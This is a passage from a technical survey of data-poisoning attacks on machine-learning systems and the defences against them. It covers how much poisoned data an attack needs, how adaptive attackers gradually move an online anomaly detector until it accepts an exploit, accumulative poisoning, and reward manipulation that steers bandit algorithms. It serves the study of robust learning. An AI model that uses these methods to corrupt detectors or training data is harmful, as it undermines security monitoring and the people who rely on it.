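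Comparing losses also gives a minimum number of poisoned examples. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so the poison must make up for the target's higher loss on the honest data. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) compares the target with any rival model. Leaving aside penalties on large parameters, the paper divides the target's extra loss on the honest data by the largest advantage that one poisoned example can give the target over the rival. The attacker needs at least that many examples.

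One experiment used census records and a support vector machine that predicted whether a person had a high income. The attacker wanted it to classify a group of low earners as high earners. For one group, the attack used 1,866 poisoned examples alongside 15,682 honest ones, and the proved minimum number of poisoned examples needed to produce the resulting model was 1,667. The gap was wider for one target in a test on handwritten digits, where the attack used 1,737 poisoned examples and the minimum was 874.

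An attacker who cared only about the model's decisions could sometimes have stopped much earlier. For another group of low earners, getting close to the target model took about 2,163 poisoned examples, but a fifth of that number led the model to classify 76% of the group as high earners.

### The breakdown point

In robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand bad data, the breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data an attacker needs to make an estimate arbitrarily wrong or otherwise useless. One sufficiently extreme value can move an average anywhere, so the average's breakdown point is close to zero in a large data set, while the median's is 50%. Ordinary linear regression also has a breakdown point close to zero, because one extreme example can make it produce any model.

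In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved that adding two outliers per input is enough to push a logistic regression model's input coefficients as close to zero as the attacker likes, however much honest data there is. The model is then useless because it gives nearly the same probability for every example. With 20 inputs and a million honest examples, 40 poisoned ones would be enough. They also proved that a given number of added outliers can't make the model's parameters arbitrarily large.

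This agrees with the threshold, because the component along the target disappears as all the parameters shrink to zero. An attacker may therefore need almost no poisoned examples to make a model useless, but more poisoned examples than honest ones to make it confident and wrong.

The outliers have to be extreme as well as mislabelled, so a defender can limit their effect by giving less weight to examples with extreme inputs. Croux and colleagues added a single outlier to 39 medical observations. As they moved it farther from the other data, the share of correct classifications fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. When they gave examples with outlying inputs zero weight, the outlier had hardly any effect.

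### Which individual cases are easy to attack

Changing a model's decision on one chosen case usually takes much less poisoned data than ruining the model, but the difficulty varies widely between cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked an 18-layer residual network by making tiny changes to 1% of its CIFAR-10 training images. They tried to get each of 100 aeroplane images classified as each of the nine other classes. On average, 79% of the attempts succeeded. For 59% of the combinations of image and class, the attack succeeded in all eight trials, but for 17% it succeeded in fewer than 40% of the trials.

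The researchers proposed a way to predict these differences without running an attack. They start with a model trained on clean data and take one step along the gradient that moves it toward assigning the attacker's class to the chosen image. The poisoning distance is the size of the smallest such step that changes the classification. They also put the parameters after this step into Lu and colleagues' formula to estimate how much poison is required.

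For eight of the ten true classes, the average poisoning distance was shorter for the attacker's easiest choice of new class than for the hardest. Ship images, for example, had an average distance of 0.085 to the easiest class, where 93% of attacks succeeded, and 0.119 to the hardest, where 67% did. Horse images clearly showed the reverse, with a longer average distance to the easiest class. Distances also varied a lot within each group, so the measure is better at ranking cases on average than at predicting any single one.

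The average estimates were all below 0.4 poisoned examples per 100 honest ones. For the damaged CIFAR-10 model in the table, the same ten-class formula gives about 33 per 100. The estimate, which Xu and colleagues call a lower bound, is one only for the parameters that the single step produces. Other parameters may change the same decision with less poison.

A simpler predictor is how consistently a model classifies an image correctly while training on clean data. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistent aeroplane images and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistent. More poison did not remove the difference. On ten of the most consistent CIFAR-10 images, raising the share of poisoned data from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%, while 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate on ten of the least consistent. On TinyImageNet, however, consistency did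 not reliably predict success, and in one comparison attacks succeeded more often on the most consistent images than on the least consistent.

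## Memory, forgetting and the speed of an attack

How hard it is to poison an online learner depends on how long the learner retains data. A learner that forgets old data gives more weight to new data, including the attacker's. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out the consequences for a learner simple enough to analyse exactly.

### A detector that follows its own average

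An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm about anything else. Security software uses such detectors to catch attacks that nobody has seen before. The detector described here represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a list of numbers, or a point in space. It keeps the average of the points it has accepted, called the centre, and accepts any new point within a fixed radius of the centre. It raises an alarm about any other point and does not learn from it. Each accepted point moves the centre slightly, so the detector can follow gradual changes in normal traffic.

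The attacker wants the detector to accept a forbidden point, such as a request that would take over the server. If that point lies three radii from the centre, the centre has to move two radii towards it. The detector rejects the forbidden point and so does not learn from it, so the attacker sends harmless points that lie just inside the boundary, on the line from the centre to the forbidden point. No other accepted points would move the centre farther in that direction. Each one pulls the centre a little closer to the forbidden point, and the boundary moves with it, so the attacker can place the next one farther out.

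The detector's boundary moves with its centre, unlike the toy learner's fixed limit on y, so it limits the size of each step but not the total distance the centre can move.

### Remembering every point

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed a detector that never forgets in 2006, in work that Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) later developed in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*. The detector starts with n honest points, and the attacker supplies everything after that. When the first attack point arrives, the average covers n + 1 points, so the new point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii. The next moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the displacement D, measured in radii, is

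D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Rearranging gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1)

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by two radii takes about 6,389 points, and moving it by five takes about 147,000. The number grows exponentially with distance because the attacker's points become part of the memory and make the centre harder to move.

Updating less often makes the attack harder still. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives a version of the bound for a detector that retrains only T times, which for a displacement of D radii is

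i ≥ n[(1 − D/T)⁻ᵀ − 1]

To move the centre the same two radii, the attacker needs about 8,300 points if the detector retrains ten times and 26,000 if it retrains three times. With two retrainings the attacker cannot move it that far, because each retraining moves the centre by less than a radius. The attacker also has to divide the points carefully between rounds because, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues explained in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), points sent early make the centre harder to move in later rounds.

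Legitimate data also shift the detector just as slowly, and Nelson acknowledges that this makes it much less useful. If the average of normal traffic moves by a small distance, a detector that has already accepted a million points needs a million new points to close half the gap, or nine million to close 90% of it.

### Forgetting old points

A detector can stay adaptable by averaging over a window of fixed size n. In the simplest version, each new point has weight 1/n and the old average has the rest:

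new centre = (1 − 1/n) × old centre + (1/n) × new point

With n = 10 this is the toy learner's update, 0.9w + 0.1y. With n = 1,000, the detector closes half of any gap within about 690 honest points and 90% within about 2,300, however long it has been running.

The attacker benefits as well. Every attack point now moves the centre by 1/n radii, so the displacement after i points is exactly

D = i/n

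A displacement of two radii takes 2,000 points instead of 6,389, and five radii takes 5,000 instead of 147,000.

Kloft and Laskov also considered other ways to forget. Discarding a stored point at random gives the same result on average. Discarding the oldest point is worse for the defender because the first n attack points all replace honest ones. Working through the updates shows that about 1,160 attack points are then enough for a shift of two radii.

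Discarding the stored point nearest to the new one keeps the stored data varied, and an attacker who adds many similar points would mostly replace their own. But in simulations with a window of 100, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack points. The rule was about as resistant as full memory when each point consisted of only a few numbers, but worse than the simple window when each point had 100. Points in a space with many dimensions tend to lie far apart, so even the nearest stored point is usually far from the new one, and replacing it moves the centre a lot.

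### Adapting to change and resisting control

The window size n determines both how closely the detector follows changes in honest data and how fast an attacker can move its centre. If the honest average drifts steadily by s radii per point, the centre trails it by about n × s radii. An attacker who supplies all the data moves the centre by 1/n radii per point. Doubling the window therefore halves the attacker's speed but also doubles the lag.

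For example, suppose normal traffic drifts by one radius every 10,000 points. With a window of 1,000 points, the centre trails the traffic by a tenth of a radius, and an attacker needs 2,000 points to move it by two radii. With a window of 10,000, the attacker needs 20,000 points, but the centre trails by a full radius, so many normal points fall outside the boundary and set off alarms.

The same lag appears in other learners. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) derives it for a learner that fits the average of its most recent tasks, where the error from lag grows with the number of tasks averaged. A short memory also causes error, even without an attacker, because random variation in a few recent points shifts the estimate. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) proves an error bound in which a larger step size reduces the lag but increases the effect of noise. The step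 size that minimizes this bound rises with the amount of real change, so an attacker can also quickly move a learner tuned for a fast-changing environment.

No choice of window removes this conflict if the attacker supplies all the data, because the attacker can send exactly the points that a real change would produce. Any learner that follows the real change will also follow the attacker. Barreno and colleagues described a similar tradeoff in which relying more on prior knowledge makes a learner harder to manipulate but less able to adapt to its data.

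Long memory also preserves poisoned data. Some intrusion detectors store past examples and retrain on them at each update so that they do not forget old threats. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that one corrupted stored example can affect every later update.

### Limiting the attacker's share

Honest traffic normally continues during an attack. In their analysis of a detector with a fixed window, Kloft and Laskov therefore assumed that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability v and from honest users otherwise.

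An attack point moves the centre 1/n radii towards the target. Honest points have their average at the original centre, so when the centre is D radii away from it, an honest point pulls it back by D/n radii on average. The expected change per arriving point is

[v − (1 − v)D]/n

The attacker's points push the centre with constant strength, while the pull from legitimate points grows with the displacement. The two balance at D = v/(1 − v), where v is the attacker's share of the traffic, and the expected displacement never exceeds this value. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre only about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With a window of 1,000, the centre covers 90% of that distance in about 2,400 points, about 120 of them the attacker's.

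The table shows what an attacker needs to cause different displacements when n is 1,000. The two middle columns assume that the attacker supplies all new data.

| Displacement in radii | Attack points, full memory | Attack points, fixed window | Share of traffic needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 33% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
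| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

Full memory only makes an attack harder, whereas a cap on the attacker's share puts distant targets out of reach on average. The limit v/(1 − v) does not depend on n, so a defender can shorten the window to follow honest change faster without raising the limit. The update rule does not enforce the cap, so something else must, such as a quota for each contributor.

The window cannot be arbitrarily short, because the limit applies to the expected displacement and chance can move the centre further. Kloft and Laskov also bounded the variance of the displacement. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, their bound allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii with a window of 1,000, and up to 0.075 with a window of 100, which is larger than the limit. An attacker who needs the detector to accept a forbidden point only once can wait until chance moves the centre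 far enough.

A fixed boundary would restrict the attacker further. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study nearly the same update, but their attacker must choose points from a set that does not move. If this set were the detector's original circle, an attacker with a share v of the traffic could move the centre by at most v radii on average, and even an attacker with all the traffic could move it by at most one radius. But a detector that learned only from points in its original circle could not follow honest traffic that moved outside it.

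### When the detector rejects honest points

The limit v/(1 − v) assumes that the detector starts from clean data and that its radius never changes. It also assumes that honest points arrive independently and lie within one radius of the original centre, and that their average stays at that centre. If the honest average drifts instead, the centre follows it with a lag, and the attacker's push adds at most v/(1 − v) radii to that lag, as long as the detector keeps accepting honest points.

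The theorem assumes that the detector always accepts honest points, however far the centre has moved. A real detector would reject honest points that fell outside the shifted boundary. These points lie on the side away from the forbidden point, so rejecting them would remove the points that pull the centre back most strongly.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Let honest points spread evenly along a line, from one radius below the original centre to one radius above it. After the attacker has moved the centre up by D radii, the detector rejects a share D/2 of honest points, and the others lie only D/2 below the centre on average. The average pull falls from D/n to

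(D/2)(1 − D/2)/n

An attacker with 5% of the traffic now stalls at about 0.11 radii, twice the earlier limit. The new pull is strongest at D = 1 and weakens after that, so an attacker with more than 20% of the traffic never stalls. Beyond two radii, the detector rejects every honest point and learns only from the attacker.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms, meaning alarms about honest points. If the detector rejects more than a share α of them, it returns to its original centre, and the operator may also switch learning off. They proved that the expected displacement is then at most

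[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

With v at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, slightly more than the 0.053 for a detector that accepts every honest point. The proof also requires honest points to be spread symmetrically around the original centre along the line of attack. In the one-dimensional example, the rule would take effect once the centre had moved just 0.01 radii.

This protection requires a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for the estimate, and only then training on it. If α is too low, learning will be off most of the time. Real changes in traffic also cause false alarms, so the rule can stop the detector from adapting just when it needs to. An attacker who only wanted to keep the detector out of date could trigger the rule deliberately.

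### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at a German research institute and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. The forbidden points were 69 attacks based on 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data. The detector had a window of 250 requests and discarded the stored request nearest to each new one. Depending on which of the 20 exploits was used, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88, before the detector accepted it. The centre moved about half as fast as the formula for a simple window predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the approximations they had to make, since an attacker has to send real strings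 of bytes and cannot place points at arbitrary positions in space.

They then calculated what share of the traffic each exploit would require. Training on 1,000 requests put the exploits between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the required shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulated attacks on the simple window closely matched these figures, first succeeding at between 4.5% and 6% of the traffic for the nearest exploit and between 14% and 16% for the farthest. A false-alarm limit of 0.5% was loose enough not to interrupt normal operation.

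An attacker would need to send many requests to supply 15% of a busy site's traffic, but on a quiet site very few might be enough. Long memory would also have offered little protection because the exploits were so close to the boundary. With 1,000 stored requests, a detector with full memory would have accepted the farthest exploit after about 196 attack points, compared with 179 for a simple window. The exponential growth in the number of attack points needed matters only for targets much farther away than any in these tests.

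More complex detectors may behave differently. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that monitor industrial plants by compressing sensor readings, reconstructing them and raising an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The operators retrain these networks regularly, using only data that raised no alarm, so an attacker has to poison them gradually. In the study, the attacker could falsify sensor readings and knew everything about the detector. Gradual poisoning worked for some types and sizes of attack, but it failed for all ten relevant attacks in a widely used data set from a water treatment plant built for research. Later that year, however, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) reported successful poisoning of the same kind of detector, again using only data that raised no alarm.

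## Attackers who watch the learner and respond

An adaptive attacker observes the learner during training and chooses each input in response. Kloft and Laskov's attacker was adaptive because he had to know where a moving boundary was to place each point just inside it. A non-adaptive attacker fixes all the poisoned data in advance, for example by planting text on web pages before a developer collects them.

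Watching the learner helps real attackers because they can't foresee the honest data it will receive. An attacker who knew the update rule, the starting state and all future honest data could calculate every later state beforehand, and so would gain nothing by watching.

### Correcting for honest data

The toy learner updates w to 0.9w + 0.1y, with labels between 0 and 10. Suppose honest and poisoned examples alternate, honest labels average 3, and the attacker wants to hold w at 5. A non-adaptive attacker who knows this average can send y = 6.8 every time, which works as long as the honest labels stay close to 3. But a long run of honest labels at 0 would move w towards 3.6, and a long run at 10 would move it towards 8.3.

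An adaptive attacker looks at w after each honest example and sends the label y = 50 − 9w, which returns w to exactly 5 every time. If an honest label of 0 has moved w from 5 to 4.5, the attacker sends 9.5. If a label of 10 has moved it to 5.5, the attacker sends 0.5. These are the most extreme cases, so the attacker never needs a label outside the permitted range. The attacker does this with the same number of examples and no knowledge of the honest data.

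### Planning several steps ahead

In more complicated learners, the attacker also has to decide how much to spend now for the sake of later steps. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated this as a planning problem. Their attacker intercepts each honest example z and can replace it with an altered example z′. The attacker knows the update rule, the current model and the data so far, but not the examples still to come or the distribution that generates them. At each step the attacker pays

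λ × g_nef(w) + g_per(z, z′)

g_nef measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, g_per measures the size of the change to the example, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to minimize the total over all steps, with later steps counting slightly less. Because g_nef counts at every step, the attacker wants to reach the target model quickly and keep the learner there.

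The attacker doesn't know which examples will come next, so they use the ones seen so far to simulate a possible sequence. They work out the best series of changes for that sequence, make only the first change, observe what happens and plan again. Engineers call this method model predictive control and use it in cars, aircraft and oil refining. The researchers also tested an attacker that used reinforcement learning to find a general rule for choosing changes. This attacker must practise on earlier data but doesn't need to know the learner's update rule.

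In a simulation, the learner sorted numbers into two clusters and kept an estimate of each cluster's centre. The true centres were −1 and 1, the estimates started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3. The researchers compared their two attackers with a greedy one, which minimized only the current step's cost, and a clairvoyant one, which knew all future data.

| Attacker | Total cost over 500 examples |
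|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning and replanning | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future raised the planning attacker's cost by less than 1%. The greedy attacker did little better than no attack because one altered example moves an estimate by at most 1% of the distance between the example and the estimate. The greedy attacker considers only the immediate gain, which hardly justifies a large change, and ignores that much of the shift lasts for dozens of steps. The other attackers made large changes early to bring the estimates near the target, and then needed only small ones to keep them there.

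The results were similar in ten tests on real data, five with logistic regression and five with clustering. In the seven tests where the planning attacker looked 80 steps ahead, it matched the clairvoyant one. In the other three, it looked only 20 steps ahead to keep the computing time for 300 examples within 24 hours, and the reinforcement learning attacker did better.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by having to estimate the data distribution. The limit shrinks as the attacker sees more data, but with the discounting in their experiments, it exceeds the largest possible total cost unless the estimate is already very accurate. The experiments are therefore better evidence than this limit that an attacker does not need to know the future.

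### A critical strength for attacks on labels

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who changes only labels, in a model simple enough to solve. A "teacher" model supplies the honest labels, and the learner, or "student", has already learned to agree with it. The attacker has a target model of the same form and replaces each honest label with a mixture:

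new label = (1 − a) × honest label + a × target's label

If a is 0, the label is unaltered, and if a is 1, the label is what the target model would predict. The attacker is penalized for the squared difference between the student's and the target's predictions, and also incurs a penalty of C × a² for altering the labels, in units that make the two penalties comparable. The attack strength is 1/C, so a stronger attacker is penalized less for altering labels.

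For linear regression with very large batches, the student settles a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target. The attacker's cost per step is then proportional to (1 − a)² + Ca², which is smallest at

a = 1/(C + 1)

The student therefore moves smoothly towards the target as the attack gets stronger, but its accuracy changes abruptly. Suppose the model classifies items by the sign of its output, and the attacker wants every answer reversed. The student's output is then 1 − 2a times the teacher's. At C = 1.1 it is about 5% of the teacher's output and still has the right sign, so accuracy is 100%. At C = 0.9 it is about −5%, and accuracy is zero. The change happens at the critical attack strength of 1, where a is one half and the student lies midway between teacher and target.

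A defender who monitored only accuracy would get no warning of this collapse, although the size of the student's outputs would have been shrinking all along.

Small batches help the attacker. With C = 1, the student settles on average 50% of the way to the target if batches are very large, 55% if each has ten examples, and 75% if each has one. A change of a given size carries the same penalty for every example but moves the student more when teacher and target disagree strongly about that example. An attacker who handles examples one at a time can concentrate on the ones with strong disagreement. Choosing a separately for each example gives the attacker the same advantage in batches of any size, but takes more computation.

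Data that the attacker can't alter weaken the attack. If the attacker can change only a share ρ of each large batch and doesn't account for the rest, the effective penalty for changing labels rises from C to C/ρ. When C = 1 and the attacker controls a tenth of the data, the student moves only 9% of the way to the target. An attacker who knew about the unaltered data could compensate by using larger values of a. But if a can't exceed 1, as when a label can only be left alone or flipped, the student can move at most a fraction ρ of the way, so an attacker with less than half of the data can't reverse this student's answers.

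### When a greedy attack is enough

Margiotta and colleagues also found that a greedy attacker could do almost as well as a clairvoyant one, which seems to contradict Zhang, Zhu and Lessard. The results differ because the two greedy attackers minimize different things. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker looks only one update ahead, but it multiplies the harm at that update by a weight, which they tuned on past data. In the linear model, a good weight is proportional to the number of steps that a shift in the student lasts, and is 50 at the learning rate in their simulations. The attacker therefore counts the harm at the next update about as many times as that harm will recur.

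This makes near-optimal attacks much easier to compute, at least for simple learners. For a small neural network, the clairvoyant attack was too hard to compute, so the experiments showed only that the greedy attack beat the other practical ones.

They then ran greedy attacks on real images, using handwritten 1s and 7s for two small models and photographs of cats and dogs for two larger networks in which only the last layer was still learning. In all four cases accuracy fell abruptly once the attacker's penalty for changing labels was low enough, and smaller batches made the attacks more effective. The larger networks didn't follow the formula at the extremes, because a penalty on large parameters kept them away from both teacher and target. None of the learners had a defence, and the attacker could alter every label.

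### Many small shifts before a large one

An attacker can use the early updates to make the learner fragile, then damage it suddenly. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 updates before attacking it. One poisoned batch of 100 images reduced its accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. In another run, the attacker first altered the images slightly over 1,000 updates, keeping accuracy in its normal range. One more batch, which the attacker had not altered, then cut accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7%.

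During the preparation, the attacker chose changes that left the model's current answers mostly intact but moved its parameters to a point where the later batch would do great harm. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) notes that spreading the effect over many model states also avoids conspicuous changes to individual images. The operator would notice nothing until after the damaging update, whereas ordinary online poisoning lowers accuracy gradually, which gives an operator time to stop training.

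The altered images made up about 4.8% of the images the model had trained on. The learner clipped its gradients, but this cap on the size of each update did not prevent the collapse. The harm from an update depends on the learner's state as well as the update's size, and this attacker had spent 1,000 updates choosing that state. But the attacker has to see the model's parameters throughout and know, or supply, the batch that will set off the collapse.

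### Learners that choose actions

Some learners influence which data they receive. One example is Zhu's program that learns from rewards which of K options to choose. It faces a bandit problem, in which it sees only the reward for the option it chose. News sites use bandit algorithms to choose articles, with clicks as rewards, and researchers have proposed them for assigning patients to treatments. The learner must try each option often enough to find the best one without spending too many rounds on the others. Its regret is the expected reward it loses compared with choosing the best option every time.

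Two common algorithms do this in different ways. Epsilon-greedy usually chooses the option with the highest average reward so far but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time passes. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each option's average, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less, and chooses the option with the highest total. If either algorithm is properly tuned, its regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T.

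Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, considered an attacker who sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. They proved that the attacker can make two common algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, choose a target option in almost every round, even if it is the worst one. The total change to the rewards is proportional to log T, where T is the number of rounds, so it only doubles between ten thousand and a hundred million rounds.

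The attacker leaves the target option's rewards alone and lowers those of the other options until the target has the highest average reward. After that, the learner tries the other options only occasionally, and the attacker needs to change rewards only when it does. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a change in almost every round.

In a simulation with two options, the attack made epsilon-greedy choose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack. Under attack, UCB chose the worse option in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without an attack.

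A good regret guarantee helps this attacker. The altered rewards form an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best option, and the faster an algorithm finds the best option, the sooner the attacker can stop altering rewards. Jun and colleagues allow changes of any size, but limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 would not prevent a similar attack. The attacker could set every reward from the other options to 0, and the learner would still settle on the target as long as the target sometimes gave a reward above 0.

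*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB over T rounds to roughly the square root of log T, and proved that no attack can do much better. This total is so small because a few large early changes can make an option look bad to UCB for a very long time. Epsilon-greedy keeps returning to every option at random, so the attacker has to keep changing rewards, and the paper proved that the total change must grow at least in proportion to log T.

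### Algorithms that tolerate some corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, looked for algorithms whose performance drops only slightly when an attacker makes small changes. One of their examples is click fraud, where bots repeatedly call up a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, to make it seem unpopular. Standard algorithms are vulnerable because they rely heavily on early results. An algorithm that permanently drops options after a poor start can lose the best one this way.

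The total corruption, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. One algorithm runs several learners at different speeds. It uses the slower ones less often, so less of the corruption reaches them and they can override the faster ones. Its regret grows in proportion to C, and it does not require the value of C beforehand.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, obtained a stronger guarantee with a simpler method. For rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

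KC + Σ (log T / Δᵢ) × log((K/δ) log T)

Here Δᵢ is the gap between the best option's average reward and option i's, and the sum covers every option except the best. The sum is close to the regret of a standard algorithm with no attacker. Corruption adds only the term KC, which doesn't grow with the number of rounds unless the attacker keeps corrupting rewards.

The algorithm works in periods, each lasting at least a fixed fraction of the total time before it, and never permanently drops an option. In each period it chooses options at random, favouring those that did well in the previous period and ignoring everything earlier. A given amount of corruption affects the averages less in a longer period, so an attacker must add more and more corruption to keep misleading the learner. Forgetting older data made the anomaly detector easier to move, but here it helps the defender because the samples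 keep getting larger.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker, who can see all the learner's past choices, fixes the changes for each round before the learner makes its random choice. To keep a worse option looking best, this attacker has to alter the better options' rewards in a large share of all rounds, so the total corruption C grows with the number of rounds T. Jun and colleagues' attacker waits for the choice and alters the reward only when the learner picks something other than the target. Such an attacker could steer even this algorithm with little total corruption, so a defender who relies on the bound must keep the current choice secret until the rewards are fixed.

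An attacker may also change the learner's choice, so that it asks for one option and receives the reward of another. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) shows that this too can control UCB, with a number of changed choices that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. The paper's defence keeps regret proportional to log T or to the total number of changed choices, whichever is larger, but the defender must know an upper limit on that number in advance.

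### When seeing the data makes learning impossible

Feedback can also determine whether a task is learnable. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) studies learners that estimate an unknown probability distribution from samples. A non-adaptive attacker must mix false data into the source before anyone draws the samples. An adaptive attacker sees the samples before adding false ones, up to a fixed share. This attacker sees the data but not the learner's state, and the learner trains only once, on the finished set.

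Earlier work showed that if a learner can estimate every distribution in some class from clean data, another learner can do so despite a non-adaptive attacker who only adds samples. The second learner's error is at most a fixed multiple of the attacker's share of the samples, plus an amount that shrinks with more data. Lechner and colleagues took a class from that work that is learnable from clean data and proved that no learner can give such a guarantee for it against an adaptive attacker, however much data the learner has.

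Each distribution in this class produces numbers from a hidden finite set and, occasionally, a tag that identifies the set. With clean data, the learner only has to wait for a tag. Suppose the true set is enormous. After seeing which numbers came up, the attacker can add tags for a much smaller set that contains all of them. The data now fit both sets, so the learner cannot tell which set is the true one, even though the two distributions are very different. If the small set is the true one, the attacker adds tags for the enormous set, and the learner has the same problem. A non-adaptive attacker could not do this, because they would have to choose the small set before knowing which numbers it must contain.

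Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived", and the proof relies on sets of unlimited size. They cite earlier results by Blanc and others showing that, for many tasks with a finite range of possible data, a method that withstands non-adaptive attackers can also withstand adaptive ones if the defender collects a larger data set and trains on a random part of it. This works because the attacker cannot tell which samples the learner will use. The extra data can still be expensive to collect. Canonne and others proved in 2023 that testing the mean of normally distributed data, a much more ordinary problem, takes more samples against an adaptive attacker than against a non-adaptive one.

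## Identifiability: what attacker and defender can find out

Most of the attackers described so far knew the learner's update rule. Real attackers may have to work it out, and a defender who wants to remove poisoned data has to work out which data are honest. Both problems concern identifiability, which is whether the available observations leave only one possible answer. The attacker's task is often easier because they can test a guess by sending an example and watching what happens.

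### Learning the update rule by experiment

System identification means estimating a system's dynamics from a record of its inputs and states. Suppose an attacker knows that the toy learner has the form

new w = a × w + b × y

but does not know a or b. If w is 5 and the attacker keeps sending y = 5, w stays at 5. That fits the true values, 0.9 and 0.1, but it also fits 0.5 and 0.5, or any other pair that adds up to 1. Sending y = 10 moves w to 5.5, and then sending y = 0 moves it to 4.95. Only a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 fit both steps.

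Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal the system's dynamics. More exactly, a sequence of single numbers is persistently exciting of order r if no weighted sum of r successive inputs, with fixed weights that are not all zero, stays at zero throughout. A constant input fails at order 2 because the difference between successive values is always zero. For a controllable linear system with n state variables, order n + 1 guarantees that the record determines both matrices, A and B.

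An attacker may not need to write down an update rule. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that plan directly from recorded data. This is possible because every possible trajectory of a linear system is a combination of recorded segments. In one simulation, a system had to reach a target position on flat terrain. With 51 recorded inputs, the minimum that theory requires, the controller did as well as one given the exact dynamics. When the terrain was bumpy, making the system nonlinear, and the measurements were noisy, the controller needed more data and some error remained.

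### The part an attacker can move

These guarantees assume a controllable system. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, asked what a single experiment reveals when the system is not controllable. Their answer depends on the visible subspace, which contains every direction the experiment can reach. It consists of all combinations of

w₀, B, Aw₀, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹w₀, Aⁿ⁻¹B

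where w₀ is the starting state. These are the columns from Kalman's rank test, together with the directions in which the starting state moves without any input.

The state can never leave this subspace, so the record contains no information about the dynamics outside it. The researchers proved that if the input varies enough, every linear system that fits the record has the same B and behaves identically within the subspace. Outside it, the systems can differ in any way. If the subspace has k dimensions, n(n − k) of the numbers describing A remain undetermined.

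The earlier learner with two parameters shows how this works. The attacker chooses only the labels of the repeated input (0.6, 0.8), and w starts at (0, 0), so it can move only along the line through (3, 4). If s is its distance along that line, each update gives

new s = 0.9s + 0.1y

A few varied labels are enough to infer this rule, but not what the learner would do to a state off the line. The record would be the same whether the learner left the sideways part of w unchanged, as gradient descent does here, or halved it at every update.

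Ulusarslan and colleagues do not discuss attacks, but their theorem implies that an attacker may need to learn only the part of a linear learner that they can move, because every state they can bring about from that start lies in the visible subspace. The attacker's ignorance of the rest gives the defender no extra protection. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) supports this inference by proving that planning from recorded data is equivalent to planning with a known model, even for uncontrollable linear systems.

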